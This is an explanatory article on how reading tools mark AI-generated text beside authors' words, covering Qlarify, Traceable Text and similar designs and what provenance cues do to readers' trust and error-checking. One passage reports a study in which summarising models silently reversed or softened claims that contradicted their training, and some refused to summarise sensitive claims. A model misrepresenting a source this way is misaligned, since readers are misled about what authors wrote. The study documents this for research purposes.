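# Telling AI-generated text from author-written text in reading tools, and what the marking does to readers' trust

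## Why readers need to know which words are the author's

Many reading tools now display text from a language model inside or beside text by a human author. Search engines place summaries above their results, phones condense newspapers' notifications, and a tool for researchers adds explanations to paper abstracts. Author-written text is text that an author or publisher released under their own name. Generated text is text that a language model produced and a tool shows to a reader, whether or not it is based on a source. Interfaces vary in how clearly they mark the boundary, and some barely mark it. Since about 2023, researchers have been measuring how the marking affects readers' beliefs and behaviour.

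In an invented example, the abstract of a scientific paper contains the sentence "We use FMs to choose the next action." Directly below it, in the same type, is the sentence "FMs are language guided models." The authors wrote the first sentence, and a language model wrote the second. The second is wrong, because FM stands for "foundation model", a large model that developers adapt to many tasks. Fok, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively Expandable Abstracts for Directed Information Retrieval over Scientific Papers*, found this mistake when they checked the output of their own tool. They also found a generated sentence containing fabricated numbers, which said that an added overhead of 0.47 seconds was 12.8% of an average episode of 3.67 seconds. The percentage is correct for those figures, so a reader who redid the calculation would not find the error without checking the paper itself.

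A reader who cannot tell AI-generated sentences from the authors' own does not know whom to hold responsible for an error. If the authors' own sentence is wrong, the reader can write to them, ask for a correction and think a little less of their next paper. Nobody put their name to the AI-generated definition of FMs, and the authors may never have seen it. A reader who takes it for theirs will blame them for any mistake in it, or quote them for a claim they never made.

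Readers who can't tell which words are the author's also don't know what to check. They can check an author's claim against the data or other people's work, but with a generated sentence they first need to check whether the paper makes the claim at all. Opening the paper will often settle this, but readers have to know that they need to look. The style won't alert them, because language models present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident prose as everything else, as *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out.

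### From StretchText to text on demand

The idea of text that expands at the reader's request predates language models. Ted Nelson, who coined the word "hypertext", proposed it in a September 1970 magazine article, which he reprinted in *Computer Lib / Dream Machines* (1974). He called it StretchText. The reader has a screen with two throttles, one to scroll the text and one to change its level of detail. Pulling the second throttle opens gaps between phrases, where new words appear one item at a time, and pushing it back shrinks the text again. The computer stores one stream of text "with extras", each coded to appear at a certain level of detail.

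Nelson was firm that authors, artists, designers and editors would make media such as StretchText, and he disliked the word "programmed" for their work. The long version of a StretchText document had the same standing as the short one because people had written and edited both. The labour this required was also a problem, and Fok and colleagues note that the original vision needed carefully written, structured text and never gained wide adoption.

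Language models remove the labour of writing the extra detail by hand. Qlarify, the tool that Fok and colleagues built, is in effect a modern StretchText for abstracts. Each expansion is text that a model generates and the tool inserts where the reader asks for more detail. *Texterial* (2026) describes a similar operation for writers. The user stretches a passage on the screen, and the system sends it to a model with the instruction to preserve the meaning. The system also puts angle brackets around the passage, using more of them for a harder stretch. In one demonstration, the model added tiny clicks of falling shell, damp feathers and morning light to a few lines about hatching ducklings.

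None of those details was in the original. A novelist may want such additions and can delete any that don't fit. In a reading tool, the same operation would add details to an author's account that the author never supplied. Another difference from 1970 is that an editor could review every level of a StretchText document before publication, whereas the reader who asks for an expansion is usually the first person to see it.

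### How generated text departs from its source

Expanding a text and summarizing it introduce largely the same faults. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) uses an invented news item about a company called TechCorp as an example. TechCorp's quarterly revenue is $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion analysts had expected. The chief executive attributes the shortfall to supply chain disruptions in Southeast Asia, and the stock falls 8% in after-hours trading.

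*An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents* (Gu, Arawjo and colleagues, 2024) defines two kinds of summary. An extractive summary consists of sentences or fragments lifted from the source, such as "The company's stock fell 8% in after-hours trading." An abstractive summary puts the content into new sentences, such as "TechCorp came in $200 million below forecasts." According to the paper, both lose information unless the document was redundant. An extractive summary at least keeps the author's words intact, but a machine chose them and the choice can mislead. For example, a summary that quotes only "TechCorp reported Q3 revenue of $2.1 billion" is verbatim but leaves out the bad news.

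Hallucination is generated content that contradicts its source or that the source does not support. The literature calls a contradiction, such as "TechCorp exceeded analyst expectations", an intrinsic hallucination. An unsupported addition, such as "TechCorp will close two factories" when the news item doesn't mention factories, is an extrinsic hallucination. The terms go back to *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), in which trained annotators compared one-sentence summaries with 500 BBC articles. They found hallucinations in more than 70% of the machine-written summaries. Most were additions, and over 90% of the additions were false. The rate is out of date because the systems tested are long obsolete.

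The remaining additions were true. One summary correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, though the article never mentioned the year, and the BBC journalist's own summary did the same. An unsupported statement can therefore be true, and researchers disagree about what to call it. Liu and colleagues classify claims as true, false or unknown against a chosen reference, which may be a document or the world at large, and count only the false ones as hallucinations. By that rule, the factory closures would be unknown if the news item were the only reference. Two evaluations can therefore report different hallucination rates for the same summaries without either being wrong. A reader who wants to know what an author wrote has reason to count all unsupported statements, whether true or false.

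Contradictions can also be systematic. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in their central claim. One version agreed with what language models have learned, and the other stated the opposite. They had 22 model versions from eight families summarise every document, and counted a summary as faithful if it reported the source's claim as written, with or without a separate disclaimer. Every model was less faithful to the documents that contradicted its training, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the largest drop, and failed to report the claim as written for about a third of those documents.

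Some failures would have been much easier for a reader to notice than others. On unsafe or socially sensitive claims, Claude Sonnet's failures were mostly refusals to write a summary, which are obvious to a reader. One version of the open model Tulu 3 reversed the claim without any signal in 46.9% of cases. The documents were artificial and many of the claims were deliberately false, so these rates do not carry over to ordinary reading. The errors are still a problem for anyone who reads a dissenting author through a summary, because they move the text towards the accepted view while keeping the author's name on it.

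A summary can also fail by omission. A summary of the TechCorp item that leaves out the fall in the stock contains nothing false, and whether it is a bad summary depends on whether the reader owns shares. Some authors classify omissions as hallucinations; *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) allows intrinsic hallucination to include the loss of crucial details. It seems better to treat omissions separately, because a reader can see a false statement and may doubt it, but an omission leaves nothing on the screen to doubt. Gu and colleagues compare omissions to messages that a spam filter wrongly discards, which nobody can find by looking at the inbox.

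### What an interface can show

A provenance cue is anything in an interface that lets a reader learn where a piece of text came from. Designers can choose from several kinds, each giving different information about the text's origin.

| Provenance cue | What it looks like | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Origin label | The words "AI-generated" above a summary | Did a model write this? |
| Typography | Colour, italics, an indented block | Where does the generated part begin and end? |
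| Placement | A summary above the article, a pop-up card, an abstract behind a click | Which text comes first, and how far away is the other? |
| Source link | A button that opens a paragraph of the original | Which passage is supposed to bear this out? |
| Support mark | A sign beside an individual claim | How far does a source bear this out? |

Fok and colleagues describe several design options for expandable abstracts. An expansion can appear in a side pane, in a pop-up card, at the end of the abstract or at the spot where the question arose, and a source link can attach to a phrase, a sentence or the whole expansion. They consider visual separation most pressing where generated and original text are interwoven, because the abstract is a text "whose provenance is known and trusted" and the expansion is not.

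An origin label shows who wrote a text, not whether it is true. If the wrong definition of FMs had been labeled "AI-generated", a correct definition from the same model would have had the same label. The label can make a reader more careful in general, but it can't show which statements to check. With a source link, the reader can sort right statements from wrong ones by following the link and reading the passage. A support mark spares the reader that work, but some person or program must first judge the support, and may judge it badly. Most of these cues are useless for omissions because there is no text on the screen to attach them to. Placement is the exception, since a reader with the author's full text in view at least has a chance of seeing what the summary left out.

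### Trust, reliance and the arithmetic of a cue

Studies of provenance cues measure both trust and reliance, which are easy to confuse. Trust is a reader's attitude towards a text or a system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the reader does, such as accepting a statement, using it or leaving it unchanged. People can distrust a system and still rely on it because they are short of time, so Ibrahim and colleagues describe the relation as nonlinear. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on decisions with AI advice and argue that trust scores do not reveal whether people rely on the advice when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong. A finding that a label "lowers trust" therefore does not establish whether the label helped anyone.

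For that, one needs two error rates:

- Overreliance = P(accept | wrong), the share of wrong statements that the reader accepts.
- Underreliance = P(reject | right), the share of right statements that the reader rejects.

The rates have different denominators, which has a larger effect than one might expect. Suppose a tool shows three readers the same 100 generated statements, 10 of which are wrong. The first reader sees no cue and accepts them all. The second sees a cue that arouses general suspicion, and rejects a fifth of the correct statements and a fifth of the wrong ones. The third sees a cue that exposes 7 of the 10 errors but also casts doubt on 2 correct statements.

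| Reader | Right statements accepted (of 90) | Wrong statements rejected (of 10) | Judged correctly (of 100) | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue, accepts everything | 90 | 0 | 90 | 100% | 0% |
| Cue that arouses general suspicion | 72 | 2 | 74 | 80% | 20% |
| Cue that exposes particular errors | 88 | 7 | 95 | 30% | 2% |

The suspicious reader cuts overreliance from 100% to 80% but is worse informed than the credulous one, making 74 correct judgements (72 + 2) rather than 90. A reader with the selective cue makes 95 (88 + 7).

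Psychologists usually separate the two effects with signal detection theory, which distinguishes sensitivity, the ability to tell true from false, from response bias, a general tendency towards one answer. Sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(FA), where H is the share of right statements accepted, FA is the share of wrong statements accepted, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. FA is the rate of overreliance, and H is one minus the rate of underreliance. The suspicious reader accepts 80% of both right and wrong statements, so d′ is zero, compared with about 2.5 with the selective cue.

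An experiment can detect this difference only if it includes right statements as well as wrong ones. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of AI labels on images with 672 participants in the United States, needed posts that paired an AI-generated image with a true claim. Fact-checking sites had too few, so the researchers rewrote the captions of false posts to make the claims true. Without such items, a blanket cue looks like a success. An experimenter who showed only the 10 wrong statements from the example would see rejections rise from none to two, but would miss the 18 right statements that readers also rejected.

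Counting correct judgements treats accepting a wrong statement and rejecting a good one as equally bad, but often they are not. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) considers community health workers in India who consult a chatbot. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on training, supervisors and colleagues, while one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) argues that underreliance can do as much harm as overreliance, and that researchers have neglected underreliance. Which paper is right depends on the setting. If general suspicion catches 2 errors and rejects 18 good statements, it is worthwhile only when accepting an error does more than nine times as much harm as losing a good statement. That may well be true for medical doses. It is harder to believe for a news summary, and the required ratio rises as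 models improve. With 1 wrong statement in 100, accepting the error would have to do more than 99 times as much harm.

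## How Qlarify marks generated expansions inside an abstract

Qlarify inserts generated sentences between the sentences of an author's abstract, so readers move back and forth between author-written and generated text within a few lines. Fok and colleagues designed the tool for researchers who skim many abstracts to decide which papers to open. A first draft of their paper appeared in October 2023, and the final version, *Qlarify* (2024), appeared at UIST, a user interface conference.

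### From an underlined phrase to the paper

Before building Qlarify, its designers listened to seven researchers think aloud as they read abstracts they had chosen. The researchers wanted definitions of jargon, concrete details such as what the "three baselines" were, explanations of dense wording, and the authors' reasons for their choices. The full paper often contained this information, and Qlarify retrieves it while the reader stays in the abstract.

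Qlarify shows the abstract in black, with some phrases underlined in blue. When the reader clicks an underlined phrase or selects any other words, a small palette with four buttons opens above them. Three are always Define, Expand and Why, and the fourth holds a question that a language model predicts the reader will want to ask. Clicking a button inserts an expansion of up to three sentences below the sentence that contains the phrase. If the model finds no answer, a brief notice appears in the corner of the screen and the abstract does not change.

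In the first draft of *Qlarify*, Fok, Chang and colleagues illustrate this with the abstract of a paper on QLoRA, a method for adapting large language models with less memory. The abstract lists "double quantization" among the paper's innovations, where quantization means storing numbers with fewer bits. A reader who clicks Define gets two generated sentences. One explains that double quantization compresses the constants left over from a first round of compression. The other reports that this saved memory without degrading performance in the paper's experiments.

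The reader can then expand the word "experiments" inside that expansion. This opens another block, which states a saving of about 0.37 bits per parameter, or roughly 3 GB for a model with 65 billion parameters. These figures are right, since QLoRA reports a reduction from 0.5 to 0.127 bits per parameter, and 0.373 bits times 65 billion is about 3 GB.

Each expansion ends with a quotation-mark button that opens a card containing one paragraph from the paper. From the card, the reader can open the PDF at that paragraph, which the viewer highlights. In the illustration, the card shows the paragraph where QLoRA introduces double quantization. That paragraph supports the expansion's definition but doesn't mention performance, so a reader who stopped at the card would have checked only half of the expansion. The nearest support for the performance claim is in the paper's next paragraph, where QLoRA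 justifies using 8-bit numbers for the second round of compression.

### How the tool finds an answer and its evidence

Qlarify uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first looks up relevant passages and a language model then writes an answer from them. The software cuts the paper into chunks of three sentences, each starting one sentence after the previous chunk. A smaller model, the encoder, converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the reader asks a question, the encoder converts that as well, and the software ranks the chunks by cosine similarity:

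sim(q, c) = (q · c) / (|q| |c|)

Here q is the vector for the question and c is the vector for a chunk. The score is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common.

The software passes the 12 highest-scoring chunks to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. Because the chunks overlap, they contain between 14 and 36 different sentences, out of several hundred in a typical paper. The software prompts the model to answer concisely in no more than three sentences, quoting verbatim where relevant, or to reply "No answer" if the excerpts don't contain an answer.

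GPT-4 chooses the phrases to underline. It lists questions that the abstract raises but does not answer, each tied to a phrase of at most three words. Qlarify then tries to expand each phrase and drops those that yield no answer. An underline therefore means the model could produce an answer, not that the authors thought the phrase important. Readers can easily take it for a sign of importance, and one participant in the first study said the underlines "tell me what to focus on".

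Qlarify picks the evidence after the model has written the answer. It compares the answer with every paragraph of the paper and displays the most similar one, which may not be among the passages the model used. That paragraph may not support the answer either, since a paragraph on the same topic can score highly even if it contradicts the answer. An expansion with a wrong number may well lead to the paragraph with the right number, which helps a reader who opens the card and compares the two. Wrong expansions also have the button, so its presence doesn't show that an expansion is correct.

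### The marks around an expansion

Readers have to work to move between a sentence and an expansion placed far from it, while an expansion close by adds clutter. Fok and colleagues placed expansions where the reader's question arose, to keep the reading flowing. They therefore had to distinguish the expansion from the abstract, whose source readers know and trust. The first draft lists colour, indentation, bold, italics and quotation marks as ways to do this. The finished tool combines colour and indentation with several other signs.

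| Mark | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Indented block below the sentence | Where the generated text begins and ends |
| Vertical bar to the left of the block | The same boundary, at a glance |
| Tag with the question, also on the left | Which question the block answers |
| Blue text that fades to light grey within seconds | Which text has just appeared |
| Purple underline in the abstract | Which phrases the reader has already expanded |
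| Quote button | The paragraph offered as evidence |
| Hide button, added before the last study | (Removes the block so that the reader sees only the abstract) |

The block's colour is weaker when the reader returns to it than when it first appears. The designers wanted a grey close enough to the abstract's black that it would not distract. Someone who returns to several nested expansions has to rely mostly on the indentation and the bars. Fok and colleagues don't mention an origin label, so readers apparently had to know already that an indented grey block came from a language model. Participants in the two laboratory studies learned how the tool worked from a tutorial. The team also deployed it at a conference, where users came through announcements on email and social media.

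The question tag may help protect authors from being judged for text that AI wrote. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), an experiment with 261 participants, readers thought less of a writer's competence and trustworthiness after learning that AI had done some of the writing. An abstract's author doesn't deserve that lower opinion in Qlarify, because the reader asked for the extra text. The tag reminds readers of this by repeating their question, though nobody has tested whether they take it that way.

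The team also tried finer source links. In one prototype, each sentence of an expansion had its own evidence. Having to reconcile several passages for one short answer confused readers and made checking harder. Three-sentence chunks were also less useful as evidence than whole paragraphs because they sometimes lacked context. The team settled on one paragraph per expansion. As a result, nothing in the QLoRA example indicates that the paragraph covers only one of the expansion's two sentences. Individual phrases could also be linked to sources, but this would require a different way of generating the text.

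### What readers did with the expansions

In the first of three studies, nine researchers, eight of them doctoral students, spent 25 minutes browsing abstracts chosen to match their interests. On average, they made 20.8 expansions across four papers. Most of these (58%) started from words inside another expansion, so participants were mostly asking about generated text. The tool went back to the paper for each answer, but a mistaken expansion could still have prompted a misguided follow-up question.

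Three of the nine participants began with a paper they already knew, to see how accurate the answers were. Others said they trusted the answers, especially because they could check the paper if needed. A source link can thus raise trust even if no one follows it. This does no harm when the answer is correct, but readers can draw the same reassurance from every expansion, including those with errors.

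For the field study, the team offered Qlarify to people attending VLDB 2023, a database conference. During the conference week and the two weeks after it, 275 people used the tool on 50 of the 248 papers in the proceedings. They were less engaged than the interviewees, making an average of 3.3 expansions each (median 2), and only 27.7% of their interactions started from generated text. They opened the evidence card for 14.8% of expansions and went on to the PDF in about 40% of those cases, or roughly 6% of all expansions.

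Checking 14.8% of the time is a low rate, but it doesn't necessarily mean readers were careless. Someone deciding whether to read a paper may not need to verify a definition, and some readers probably knew enough to judge the answer without help. Fok and colleagues also note that readers may have opened the evidence as a quick way into the paper, so the 14.8% may include some who weren't checking anything.

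The third study compared Qlarify with a manual condition and a question-answering condition. Twelve researchers drew up reading lists for an imagined seminar on human-computer interaction, working for 15 minutes under each of the three conditions. In the manual condition, they had abstracts and PDFs. In the question-answering condition, they could also type questions into a field below the abstract, and the answers appeared in a box beneath it.

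| Average per participant | Manual | Question answering | Qlarify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | – | 9.6 | 15.0 |
| PDFs opened | 5.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Seconds spent in PDFs | 539 | 262 | 201 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Participants spent about 60% of the session in PDFs when they had nothing else, and 22% when they had Qlarify. A plain question field cut the time by half, so most of the drop came from being able to ask questions. With only 12 participants and standard deviations near 100 seconds, the further difference between the question field and Qlarify could be due to chance. Ten of the 12 followed an expansion's evidence into the PDF at least once. They stayed for 32 seconds on average, compared with 56 seconds when they opened a PDF from its title.

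A skimming tool should reduce the time readers spend in the PDF, but that also gives them fewer chances to come across a sentence that contradicts an expansion. Several participants worried that by relying on the easier option, newer researchers would not develop the skills that come from sorting through the literature themselves.

Participants also rated how accurate and reliable the information was. Their ratings on all the survey questions leaned towards Qlarify over the question field, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Because the same method generated the answers in both conditions, a real difference in the accuracy and reliability ratings would mean that the interface raised trust without making the answers more accurate. A larger study would be needed to test this.

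### Errors that nobody reported

Members of the research team checked 120 expansions from the field study against the papers, 30 for each of the four buttons. They found 105 (87.5%) entirely accurate. Seven (5.8%) contained wrong details, including the misread acronym and fabricated overhead figures quoted earlier, and references to the wrong section of a paper.

The remaining eight (6.7%) had missing content. They contained statements that the paper gave no explicit details on some point, often when the details were in a table. The software had flattened tables into ordinary text, and the retrieved chunks sometimes lacked the relevant passage. Fok and colleagues treat these cases as a separate category from inaccurate details. But they are damaging to the paper's author, because the reader is told that the paper omits something it in fact reports. That could decide whether a reader considers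 the paper careful enough to be worth reading. Counting both kinds of error, one expansion in eight misled the reader about the paper.

None of the nine interviewees explicitly noticed an error. They made about 187 expansions, and at the error rate found in the field study, about 11 of those would have contained a wrong detail. This estimate is rough because the interviewees read different papers. Some may also have had doubts they didn't voice. The team found the errors only by extensively checking the expansions against the papers.

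The field study makes it possible to estimate how many errors pass unchecked. Per 1,000 expansions:

- With a wrong detail: 1,000 × 7/120 ≈ 58
- With a wrong detail and the evidence unopened: 58 × (1 − 0.148) ≈ 50

The second line assumes that readers are equally likely to open the evidence for right and wrong expansions, which nobody measured. Readers may be more likely to check a claim that looks odd, in which case fewer than 50 errors would go unchecked. There could even be none, if all 58 were among the 148 expansions that readers did check. Readers may also be less likely to check precise-looking figures, in which case the number would be between 50 and 58. The interviews give little reason to think that readers could spot the wrong expansions.

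The estimate of 58 per 1,000 is uncertain because it rests on seven cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 29 to 116. The sample also weighted each button equally, whereas field users clicked Expand almost three times as often as Why.

A reader who opens the card may still miss the mistake, because the paragraph on it may not cover the faulty sentence. Assuming independence again, readers would have opened the card for eight or nine of the 58 wrong expansions and gone on to the paper for three or four.

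The error rates are for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is long obsolete, so they don't apply to current models. How often expansions get checked depends on readers, and may not have improved. If a model made a tenth as many errors and readers checked as often, about 5 in 1,000 expansions would contain an error and go unchecked, instead of 50. But readers might well check less often once errors became rare.

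### Whether the marks themselves help

No group in the three studies used Qlarify with its expansions unmarked and set in the author's type, so the studies don't show what the indentation, bars and colours contributed. The question-answering condition comes closest to a comparison, but it put the generated text in a separate box and lacked the underlines, suggested questions and source links. Participants' satisfaction could have come from any of these differences.

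To test the marks directly, researchers could give two groups of readers the same expansions, some with planted errors, and mark the expansions for only one group. They would then ask readers which sentences the paper's authors had written, and count how many right and wrong statements each group accepted. The marks would probably help readers identify the authors' sentences, because an indented block is hard to mistake for part of the surrounding paragraph. There is less reason to expect them to help readers tell right statements from wrong ones, because the marks, like an origin label, are the same on both.

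Later work on Qlarify has not filled the gap. *Human-AI Mechanisms for Scholarly Knowledge Synthesis* (Fok, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, presents the tool with the same three studies. It also introduces DimInd, which arranges findings from many papers in a table. Clicking a snippet in the table opens a longer summary, from which the reader can open the PDF with the relevant paragraphs highlighted. Like Qlarify, DimInd lets readers trace generated text back to its source, but it does not place that text among an author's sentences.

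*The Hallmark Effect* (Hoque, Shelton and colleagues, 2024) describes HaLLMark, an editor for people who write with GPT-4 and need to account for its use to publishers. Text that a writer pastes from the model turns orange. Any part the writer rewrites loses its colour and counts as the writer's own. Writers can also mark a passage green to show that AI influenced it. The designers considered detecting such influence automatically, but the methods they tried were too unreliable.

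Thirteen published creative writers each wrote two stories in 20-minute sessions, one with HaLLMark and one with an ordinary editor and chat window. Text taken verbatim from the model made up 3.48% of the stories written with HaLLMark and 13.66% of the others. The writers asked for new text about as often in both conditions (6.3 and 5.7 requests on average), so with HaLLMark they seem to have kept less of it or reworded more. One writer said the highlighting and the pie chart of AI use had encouraged them to change the model's text. HaLLMark also displayed a timeline of prompts, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the highlighting from that of the charts.

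HaLLMark's colour means something different to a reader than Qlarify's grey. Nobody edits a Qlarify expansion, so it stays grey while it is on the screen. In HaLLMark, a generated sentence turns black when a writer retypes it in new words, even if it still contains a fabricated figure. The colour shows who typed the words, not whether anyone checked them. Hoque and colleagues suggest that writers could share the coloured document with reviewers, publishers and readers, who would need to know that black text may not have been verified. The study doesn't address errors, because the researchers chose creative writers partly to avoid the problem of hallucination.

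Some writers also disliked having their text marked. Two participants thought the display might make writers nervous about seeming to overuse AI, and another feared that readers would nitpick. *Plotania* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reaction to another co-writing tool. Showing writers what the AI had contributed made them more aware of it, but also made them anxious about their identity as writers and led them to use the AI less. The colour of Qlarify's expansions doesn't raise these concerns for an abstract's author, because it doesn't show whether the author used AI.

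*DraftMarks* (Siddiqui, Nasseri and colleagues, 2025) presents marks designed for readers instead. It shows masking tape over text that a writer inserted from a model, smudges where the model changed the tone of existing text, and eraser crumbs to indicate heavy revision. If the writer has altered an inserted passage, the tape looks crumpled, and clicking it brings back the model's original wording for five seconds. Readers can therefore still see that the passage began as generated text, which HaLLMark's colour would no longer show.

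In the evaluation, 70 participants read AI-assisted essays either with these marks or with the writer's chat history alongside. Those with the marks understood better how the essay had been written. Both groups had information about the AI's part in the writing, and no group read the essays without it. The result suggests that readers make better use of provenance information when it is in the text than when they have to work it out from a record beside it. It doesn't show whether they would also catch more factual errors.

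Colour can show more than who wrote a passage if the system first sorts the generated text. *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) describes InkSync, an editor in which GPT-4 suggests changes to a draft and flags any suggestion that adds information the writer did not supply. The editor then displays a warning and offers search queries for checking the claim. In a later audit, generated text with new information appears in yellow and other generated text in grey. Once an auditor has judged a passage, it turns green for verified, red for incorrect or orange for unsure. The researchers examined 200 suggestions by hand and agreed with the model's flag on 97.5% of them.

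The verification step reduced the number of inaccurate edits that writers accepted by 44%, and the audit helped to identify up to 73% of inaccurate edits. These results are much better than general suspicion would give, but they come from the whole procedure. The search queries may account for most of the improvement, with the yellow only showing people where to start. In Qlarify, every expansion is meant to add information that the abstract lacks, so every block would be yellow. To be useful there, the colour would have to depend on a comparison with the full paper.

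Knowing who wrote a text can also change how people treat human-written text. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), participants edited scientific abstracts that were either written by people or generated by AI. When they did not know the source, they made fewer changes to the AI-generated abstracts. Disclosing the source weakly reversed this, mainly because participants then made fewer changes to the human-written ones. The experiment labelled whole abstracts and measured editing, so it is only indirect evidence about marks within a text. Still, Qlarify's grey blocks might make readers more lenient towards the author's black sentences without making them stricter with the grey ones. Testing this would require planting errors in both the abstract and the expansions.

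## Keeping the author's words in view with Traceable Text and GP-TSM

Qlarify's readers had to open the evidence card to see the paper's own wording, and they usually didn't. Two designs from 2024 keep the author's whole text on the screen. Traceable Text places a generated summary beside its source and links the two phrase by phrase. GP-TSM (Grammar-Preserving Text Saliency Modulation) turns the less essential words of the author's text grey and shows no generated sentences.

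### Linking a summary to a doctor's note

In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) tried their design on progress notes, which doctors write during a patient's visit. Some countries give patients the right to read these notes, but the notes are full of shorthand. In the paper's example, a doctor wrote "II/VI SEM at apex radiating to axilla", meaning a fairly faint heart murmur that carries towards the armpit. In GPT-4's summary, this became "an abnormal heart sound". When a reader moves the pointer over that phrase, it and the doctor's words turn a deeper blue.

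The links also run from the note to the summary, so a reader puzzled by the shorthand can point at it to find the plain version. Linked phrases in the summary are light blue from the start. The note stays unmarked until the reader points at a linked passage or holds down the Option key to highlight all linked passages.

A chain of three prompts to GPT-4 produces the summary and the links:

1. Summarise the note briefly and without jargon, covering what would matter to a non-expert.
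2. Split the summary into claims, as small as possible, that together cover nearly all of it.
3. Match each claim to a passage in the note.

A hallucination can show up in two ways. If the model finds no passage for a claim, the claim has no blue highlight, which suggests that the note may not support it. If the model links the claim to the most closely related passage, the reader can compare the two. According to one summary, the doctor had requested more tests to monitor a patient's blood pressure, but the linked line in the note recorded stable hypertension and an instruction to continue as before. The tool gives no warning of such a mismatch, so the reader has to notice it.

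A link can also point to slightly the wrong words. In the murmur example, the highlighted passage begins one word too early, with "rubs". The doctor had written "without gallops, rubs", meaning that these two other abnormal sounds were absent. Someone who read only the highlighted words could conclude that the patient had a rub, a sign of inflammation around the heart. Because the whole note is on the screen, the reader can see "without" two words to the left.

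### What the links did for readers

Kambhamettu and colleagues recruited 21 people, 16 of them from a university-affiliated council of patients and families, and analysed the results of the 20 who finished. The median age was 60. Each participant answered four questions about notes whose summaries contained real GPT-4 hallucinations, then four about notes whose summaries and links doctors had verified. Half of the summaries in each set had links. For the other half, participants had only the note and the summary. Every question had five options, and participants had to tick exactly the right combination, so a guess had about a 3% chance of success.

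| | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, summaries with hallucinations | 12.5% | 70% |
| Average time, summaries with hallucinations | 2.9 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| Correct answers, verified summaries | 75% | 90% |

When the summary contained a hallucination, Traceable Text's links raised the number of correct answers from 5 to 28 out of 40. With verified summaries, the number rose from 30 to 36 out of 40, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

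Participants without links also had the doctor's note, and they still got 35 of 40 questions wrong. Having the source evidently helps readers little if they have to search it themselves. Most of these participants probably answered from the summary, though the study didn't record where they looked. The links took readers straight to the relevant line, which would explain why they were faster and more accurate with links.

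Participants were right one time in eight in one condition and seven times in ten in the other, but neither their confidence in their answers nor their ratings of difficulty differed significantly between the two.

The questions exaggerate how often a reader would benefit, because the researchers wrote them so that the answers depended on the hallucination. When doctors reviewed 34 other GPT-4 summaries of medical notes, they found fabrications in three and unsupported extrapolations in three. A summary in the study had about 16 linked claims. If each faulty summary contains one wrong claim, roughly one claim in 90 is wrong (6 out of 34 × 16), and most questions a patient might ask would not involve it. The result also rests on only four faulty summaries, and GPT-4's error rate is out of date.

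The study also provides little evidence about underreliance. Before asking about the verified summaries, the researchers told participants that experts had checked them all, so participants had little reason to reject a correct statement. A patient at home has no such assurance and might doubt a correct phrase because its link looks odd.

At the end, participants read one of their own medical notes with the links. Some started from the summary, and three of them followed every link. Others started from the note and used the links to understand it. One participant found an error in the doctor's note, so the author's text can be wrong too.

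### Links made after the summary or during it

Like Qlarify, Traceable Text looks for evidence after the model has written the text, so a link may not lead to the passage that a claim came from. A patient who only wants to know whether the note supports a statement may care less about this than about whether the linked passage supports it.

Doctors checked 159 links across ten notes and judged 129 (81%) completely correct. In another 18, the summary strayed slightly from the note's meaning. One of these linked "sore throat and cough" to "rhinopharyngitis", an illness that often but not always causes both. The remaining 12 were wrong, mostly because the claim in the summary was a hallucination, though some covered only part of the relevant text, such as one of two sentences. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a wrong link could make readers overestimate a summary's accuracy.

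Experts can correct the links before a patient sees them, but this took 10 to 25 minutes for a typical 150-word summary and 300-word note. A hospital might accept that for a leaflet with thousands of readers, but it would be hard to justify for a note that one patient will read once.

*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes SymGen, a method in which the model writes references into the text itself. SymGen works on structured data, such as the statistics of a basketball game. To give the visiting team's city, the model writes the name of the field that contains it, and ordinary software replaces the name with "Portland". A reader who points at a number in the finished report sees which field it came from.

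The software uses the reference to fetch the number, so the two always match, whereas a claim and its link in Traceable Text may not. The model can still choose the wrong field, but in reports on 20 games, more than 99% of the references were right. For comparison, the researchers had a simple program search finished reports for values that matched the data. It chose the right field only 35% to 46% of the time, because the same number can appear in several fields and a program that matches values alone can't distinguish 10 rebounds from 10 assists.

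In one version of SymGen, the model writes an ordinary report first and then rewrites it with references. The software still fetches each referenced value from the data, so a reader can rely on the reference to show where the value came from. SymGen therefore differs from Traceable Text more in making the displayed number depend on the reference than in when the reference is added.

Sixty people each checked four game reports against the data, two with references and two without. In the faulty reports, the researchers had swapped one reference for another whose value differed by no more than two. Participants were equally likely to identify errors either way, but with references they took 20% less time and felt 5% more confident.

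Traceable Text's readers, by contrast, became much more accurate. One possible reason is that Torroba Hennigen and colleagues asked people to look for errors and paid them extra for correct answers. Most may have checked every number with or without references, so the references only saved them time. The patients in Traceable Text had to answer a question about their care, and without links they had less reason to suspect the summary. If so, links improve accuracy most when readers would not otherwise have checked.

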